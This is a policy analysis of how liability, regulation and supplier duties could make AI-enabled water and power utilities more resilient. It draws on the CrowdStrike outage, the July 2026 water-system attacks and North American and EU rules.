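Victims of an outage often have no legal claim. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss lost his running water because an electric pump supplied it. He went to the basement for water, fell on the dark stairs and was injured. New York's highest court held in 1985 that he could not sue the power company, because his landlord, not he, was its customer for the building's shared areas. In 1928 the same court had rejected a claim by a warehouse owner whose building burned down after a water company failed to keep up the pressure in the hydrants. The judges reasonably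 feared that such claims would have no natural limit, but barring them gives utilities less reason to prevent the failures that spread furthest.

Some utilities have other reasons to take care. The board of a town's water system answers to the people who drink the water, unlike a private supplier's board. However, voters see their water bills every month but may never find out whether a controller has a password. Lenders also take security into account. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Fitch consider resilience more important than prevention when they judge how a cyberattack affects a utility (Geller, 2026, *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings*). If a worse rating added 0.2 percentage points to the interest on $100 million of debt, the utility would pay $200,000 more a year. That is a real incentive for a large borrower, but a worse rating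 would barely affect a village with little debt.

Of the test's determinants, administrative cost differs most between power and water. The high-voltage grid has relatively few operators, so inspecting them is practical. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Far fewer companies supply their equipment and software, so supervising the suppliers would be cheaper than inspecting every system.

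### The CrowdStrike outage

The best precedent for a fault that spreads through many operators at once is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, although it did not involve a failed AI model. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. The crashes stopped flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand.

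CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that made its program read a 21st input when the program had received only 20. Earlier tests missed the error because none of them made the program check the 21st input. The company also sent the update to all its customers at about the same time. If it had started with 1% of the computers and waited a few hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

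Parametrix, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10–20%. The estimated loss was more than CrowdStrike's revenue for the previous financial year, about $3.1 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights and put its losses at over $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to an amount in the single-digit millions, which is less than 2% of what Delta said it had lost.

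Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. In May 2025 a judge let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, partly because Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The gross negligence claim matters because a contract may not protect a company from liability for it. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by passengers in 2025, finding that federal airline law blocked it. In January 2026 the same judge dismissed a lawsuit by shareholders, who said that CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing.

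Customers did not punish CrowdStrike much either. Several months after the outage, it was still retaining about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. Replacing security software across a large company is difficult, and replacing the controls of a water plant is harder. CrowdStrike introduced staged updates and gave customers more control over when to install them. This reform was useful, but it came only after the damage, and other suppliers have no obligation to copy it.

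### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in a plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. It also lists ten kinds of risk. Some are familiar from other industries, such as poor data, drift, weak security and outputs that nobody can explain. Others matter more in a plant, including alarms that overload staff, software that does not work with old equipment, and workers who forget how to run the machinery themselves.

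The agencies tell owners to ask first whether a simpler, established technology would do the job. For those that go ahead, the main requests are these:

- **Human approval.** Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If a model can change the control logic, a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor should bring in the operator.
- **Fallback.** Each AI-enabled process should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the model's outputs must become before they switch, and write down how to bypass it.
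- **Supplier disclosure.** Suppliers should list the software in their products, say where the models run and explain how they use the plant's data. Owners should also ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier.
- **One-way data flow.** The plant should send data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access back in.

One-way data flow is particularly effective because it does not depend on the model being accurate or secure. An intruder who takes over a maintenance forecasting model in the cloud can give bad advice but cannot send commands to the pumps. One-way flow also prevents operators from controlling a plant from the cloud, since commands have to travel inwards. This is a small loss for most utilities, but a company that coordinates thousands of batteries needs to send them instructions.

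Human approval works well for slow decisions, such as changing a chemical dose, but it cannot work for a device that must disconnect a damaged power line in a fraction of a second. For such a device, protection has to come from fixed limits outside the model.

A large power company can probably get its suppliers to agree to most of this, but a town with three water workers cannot, because the supplier can refuse to negotiate and sell to other customers instead. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so even a willing supplier has no settled standard to meet.

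### Binding rules in North America and Europe

Some utilities already have legal duties that cover part of the same ground.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main requirements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid security standards | Operators of the high-voltage grid and larger power stations | Access control, separate networks, control of changes, recovery plans, checks on suppliers | Most local power lines; no test of a model's accuracy |
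| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large operators in energy, water and other sectors, and cloud companies | Risk management, supplier security, backup plans, incident reports | Most small utilities |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that governments identify as critical | Risk assessments and plans for floods, sabotage and other hazards | Suppliers of AI |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | Accuracy, robustness, security, human oversight | AI that is not a safety component |
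| US drinking-water law | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment and an emergency plan, reviewed every five years | No minimum level of security |

Mandatory grid rules exist partly because voluntary ones failed. The official investigation of the 2003 blackout found that the utility FirstEnergy had broken the industry's voluntary reliability standards, and its first recommendation was to make them enforceable. Congress did so in 2005. An industry body, NERC, now writes the standards, a federal agency approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 security violations.

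These standards would protect a computer that runs an AI model much as they protect any other computer, but they don't assess how well the model works. They also grade sites by size, which can miss a supplier that many sites share. If one company's software manages 500 batteries of 20 megawatts each, it influences 10,000 megawatts, the capacity of several large power stations. Yet each battery is small enough that its owner may have few or no security duties. Operators also sometimes make changes to fall below a threshold, as the power plants that removed their diesel generators did.

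Under NIS2, managers must approve their organisation's security measures and can themselves be liable for neglecting them. Operators must send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, and the most important operators risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 generally exempts businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. The directive on critical entities covers physical hazards. Governments had until July 2026 to name those entities, which then have to assess their risks and plan for disruption.

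The AI Act's high-risk class includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes these as components that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A model that schedules pumps to use cheap electricity might therefore fall outside the class, even though its mistakes could leave a town without water. Guidance on the Act should classify such a model by the harm it could do rather than by its supplier's intended purpose.

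American water law is the weakest of these. Larger water systems must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have assessed their risks, but they do not have to meet any particular standard. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections. Three states and two water associations sued, a court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it. In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic planning requirements.

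### What failed in the 2026 water attacks

Attackers exploited this weakness in July 2026. CISA counted more than 100 water systems targeted that month, all with equipment that anyone could reach from the internet (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*). At least 12 states reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*), and McLaughlin names the city of Plymouth among the targets in Minnesota. An industry group has spoken of "hundreds" of systems, but CISA's lower figure is the federal count.

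The controllers were often connected directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026) adds that many devices had default passwords or none, and that nothing separated them from the rest of the network. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that the intruders changed passwords and network addresses, which could lock out the staff. Officials suspected hackers linked to Iran, but the government had not formally blamed anyone by late August.

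Missing passwords and exposed modems are enough to explain these intrusions without AI. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, argues that attackers now use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers. If so, a small town can no longer expect to go unnoticed, because searching for an exposed pump takes almost no effort.

The July attacks are another reason to put ordinary security first, because a rule about poisoned training data would not have kept the intruders out. Ordinary security also protects AI, since an intruder who can change a controller's settings can usually interfere with any model the controller runs. AI-specific duties compete with ordinary security for a utility's money only after the utility has basic protections in place.

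The attacks also weaken the case for relying on advice alone, because CISA had been warning about exposed controllers for years. A requirement is not enough without enforcement, either. Greig reports that a government audit found only 7 of 22 federal agencies had fully met a White House requirement, due in September 2024, to list their connected equipment.

### Whether staff could run the plant by hand

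Several towns got through July because someone still knew how to operate the pumps manually. Many industrial organisations may not be able to rely on manual operation. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 15% said they could keep critical processes running safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they partly could, and 40% did not know.

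Their leaders were much more confident. Every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running, either on isolated controls or by hand, if an attacker took over its office network. The leaders answered a slightly different question and there were fewer of them, so the comparison is rough. Still, only 58% of the leaders' practice exercises were required to include the plant managers and front-line workers who would have to run the equipment.

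Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that the share of surveyed organisations with an incident in the past year rose from 22% to 34%. The trend is worrying, even though the survey covers many industries and people who answer a security survey may not be typical. A third of organisations were using AI or other automation to cope with staff shortages. This could make the problem worse, because a plant that buys AI after losing experienced workers has fewer people who can take over when the AI fails.

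A worked example shows why a utility may neglect manual operation. Suppose a water system serves 50,000 people, and a day without water costs each of them $100. Once every 20 years, on average, the automatic controls fail for five days. Trained staff would restore water after one day, while untrained staff would have to wait for the controls to come back. Training would therefore prevent four days without water, saving $20 million per failure, or an average of $1 million a year. If drills and spare equipment cost $100,000 a year, the benefit to the town is ten times the cost.

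Training is a poor investment for the utility's own accounts. If the utility loses $1 in sales per person per day, training saves it $200,000 every 20 years, or $10,000 a year. A board that cares about residents may pay for the training anyway, but one under pressure to keep bills down may postpone it another year, and nobody will notice the delay until the controls fail.

Practice probably helps organisations recover faster. Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least once a year and include industrial systems in them, 46% said they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Respondents were predicting their recovery times, not reporting measured ones, and well-run organisations may be better at both planning and repairs.

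### Keeping a way back

A fallback is cheapest to build before a plant depends on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the security consequences ever since. *Load-Bearing* proposes that governments and companies apply established methods for managing risky technology to AI in infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. It also argues that heavy investment in AI makes this a good time to pay for resilience.

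Suppose a manual bypass for an AI-controlled pump costs $20,000 during construction and $200,000 afterwards. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the bypass is below 10%, and counting any harm in the meantime would lower that threshold. The same reasoning does not justify every early rule, because a detailed accuracy test written in 2026 might be out of date by 2028 and expensive to replace. Early duties should therefore focus on keeping options open, through bypasses, spare controls and contracts that let the owner switch a model off.

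Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI is becoming part of running the grid but itself depends on electricity, water and communications. A model in a distant data centre may help a power company during normal operation but become unreachable in a blackout, just when staff are busiest. A fallback that relies on the same phone network or cloud company as the model is of little use, so drills should include losing both.

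Dependence on a supplier can be a similar weakness. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would have to shut down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, and only 10% said they could continue indefinitely.

### What small utilities can afford

Small utilities say they cannot afford new duties, and many are right. The great majority of American water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people. If each of the 152,000 systems had to spend $100,000 a year on security and training, the total would be $15.2 billion a year. Much of that would be wasted, because the count includes campsites and rural schools that have their own wells and little equipment that could be hacked.

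The example above gives a different answer for a village of 1,000 people. Four days of water are worth $400,000 to the village, or $20,000 a year if the controls fail once in 20 years. A programme costing $100,000 a year would cost five times what it saved. A $5,000 version, with written instructions and one afternoon of practice, would still be worthwhile. Changing a password or disconnecting a modem costs less than that, so even operators of very small systems should have to do both. Duties should grow with the number of people who depend on the system and with how much control the AI has.

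Public money can pay for some of this. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* describes utilities' requests for more resources. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports that support has grown since the attacks for combining money with stricter oversight. Funding and duties should come together, because utilities may not maintain equipment bought with an unconditional grant, and may produce only paperwork if a duty comes without money. The $5,000 version would cost at most $760 million for every system in the country, and much less if it went only to those with connected controls. A state could also employ a shared team of engineers, with 50 villages each paying for a few days of help a year.

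Private water companies have less reason to oppose a rule. Westerling reports in *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards* that their trade association called for stronger standards after the Minnesota attacks. These companies can often pass approved costs on to customers, and a rule would also bind neighbouring water systems whose failures damage public trust in everyone's water. Their support is evidence that large operators can afford the rules, but not that villages can.

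Placing more of the duties on suppliers would help small utilities most. Suppose a supplier sells the same pump model to 2,000 utilities, and thoroughly testing each year's versions costs $3 million. Even if the supplier passes on the whole cost, each utility pays $1,500 a year, and no village could do the same tests for that price. The supplier could also ship controllers that don't work until someone sets a password, which would protect even utilities with no technical staff. Regulators should watch for two risks, however, because suppliers might abandon small customers or raise prices so much that villages keep older, less secure equipment.

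Banning low liability caps is a less promising way to hold suppliers accountable. A utility can claim from the supplier only what it has lost itself, and if residents cannot sue the utility, its losses may be little more than repairs and missed sales. In the example of 50,000 people, five days without water cause $25 million of harm, but the utility loses only $250,000 in sales. Even with no cap, the supplier might owe the utility about 1% of the harm. A higher cap would matter more where the customer has large losses of its own, as Delta did.

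### Which duties to impose, and on whom

Every operator with connected controls should have to take them off the public internet, separate them from the office network and replace default passwords. This requirement passes the test easily, because the measures are cheap and attackers got into water plants that lacked them in at least a dozen states. A federal rule for water could work like the grid's, with an industry body writing detailed standards and a government agency approving and enforcing them. Inspectors could scan for exposed equipment remotely, which would cost far less than visiting 152,000 water systems.

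Operators that serve many people should also have to hold a yearly exercise to show that they can run without AI. The people who would do the work should take part, and the exercise should last long enough to reveal problems such as too few staff for the night shift. An operator of a few pumps needs only written instructions and a short drill.

If a model controls equipment directly, its supplier should have to present a safety case. The case should include fixed limits that the model cannot change, tests with false sensor readings, and evidence that the system switches safely to ordinary controls. Models that only advise need lighter treatment, such as a record of missed faults and false alarms, unless the operator cannot otherwise detect the danger. The alarm system that failed before the 2003 Northeast blackout would have needed the stricter treatment.

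Suppliers should install updates in stages. A supplier with 400 plants could begin with four, so that a faulty update could stop only four plants instead of 400. The four should not all be in the same region. Urgent security repairs may have to move faster, but even an hour's trial on a few machines would have caught CrowdStrike's mistake. Suppliers should also have to tell every customer what AI a product contains and where it runs. If a supplier discovers that the AI gives dangerous advice, it should have to warn every customer.

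Regulators also need to know which utilities depend on the same model or cloud company. A confidential register of these dependencies would take operators a few hours a year, and a regulator could use it to find the models whose failure would affect the most people and test those first. Utilities that train a model together should meet a common standard for protecting the data they share, because weak security at one could expose the others' records.

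Requiring approval before a utility uses any AI fails the test. It would delay useful tools such as leak detection and maintenance forecasts, which can prevent outages, and it would occupy inspectors who should be looking for exposed controllers. Requiring a person to approve every automatic action also fails, because some actions have to happen faster than anyone can read the request. Compulsory insurance for suppliers would compensate only victims with a legal claim, so it would do much less in this industry than where injured people can sue.
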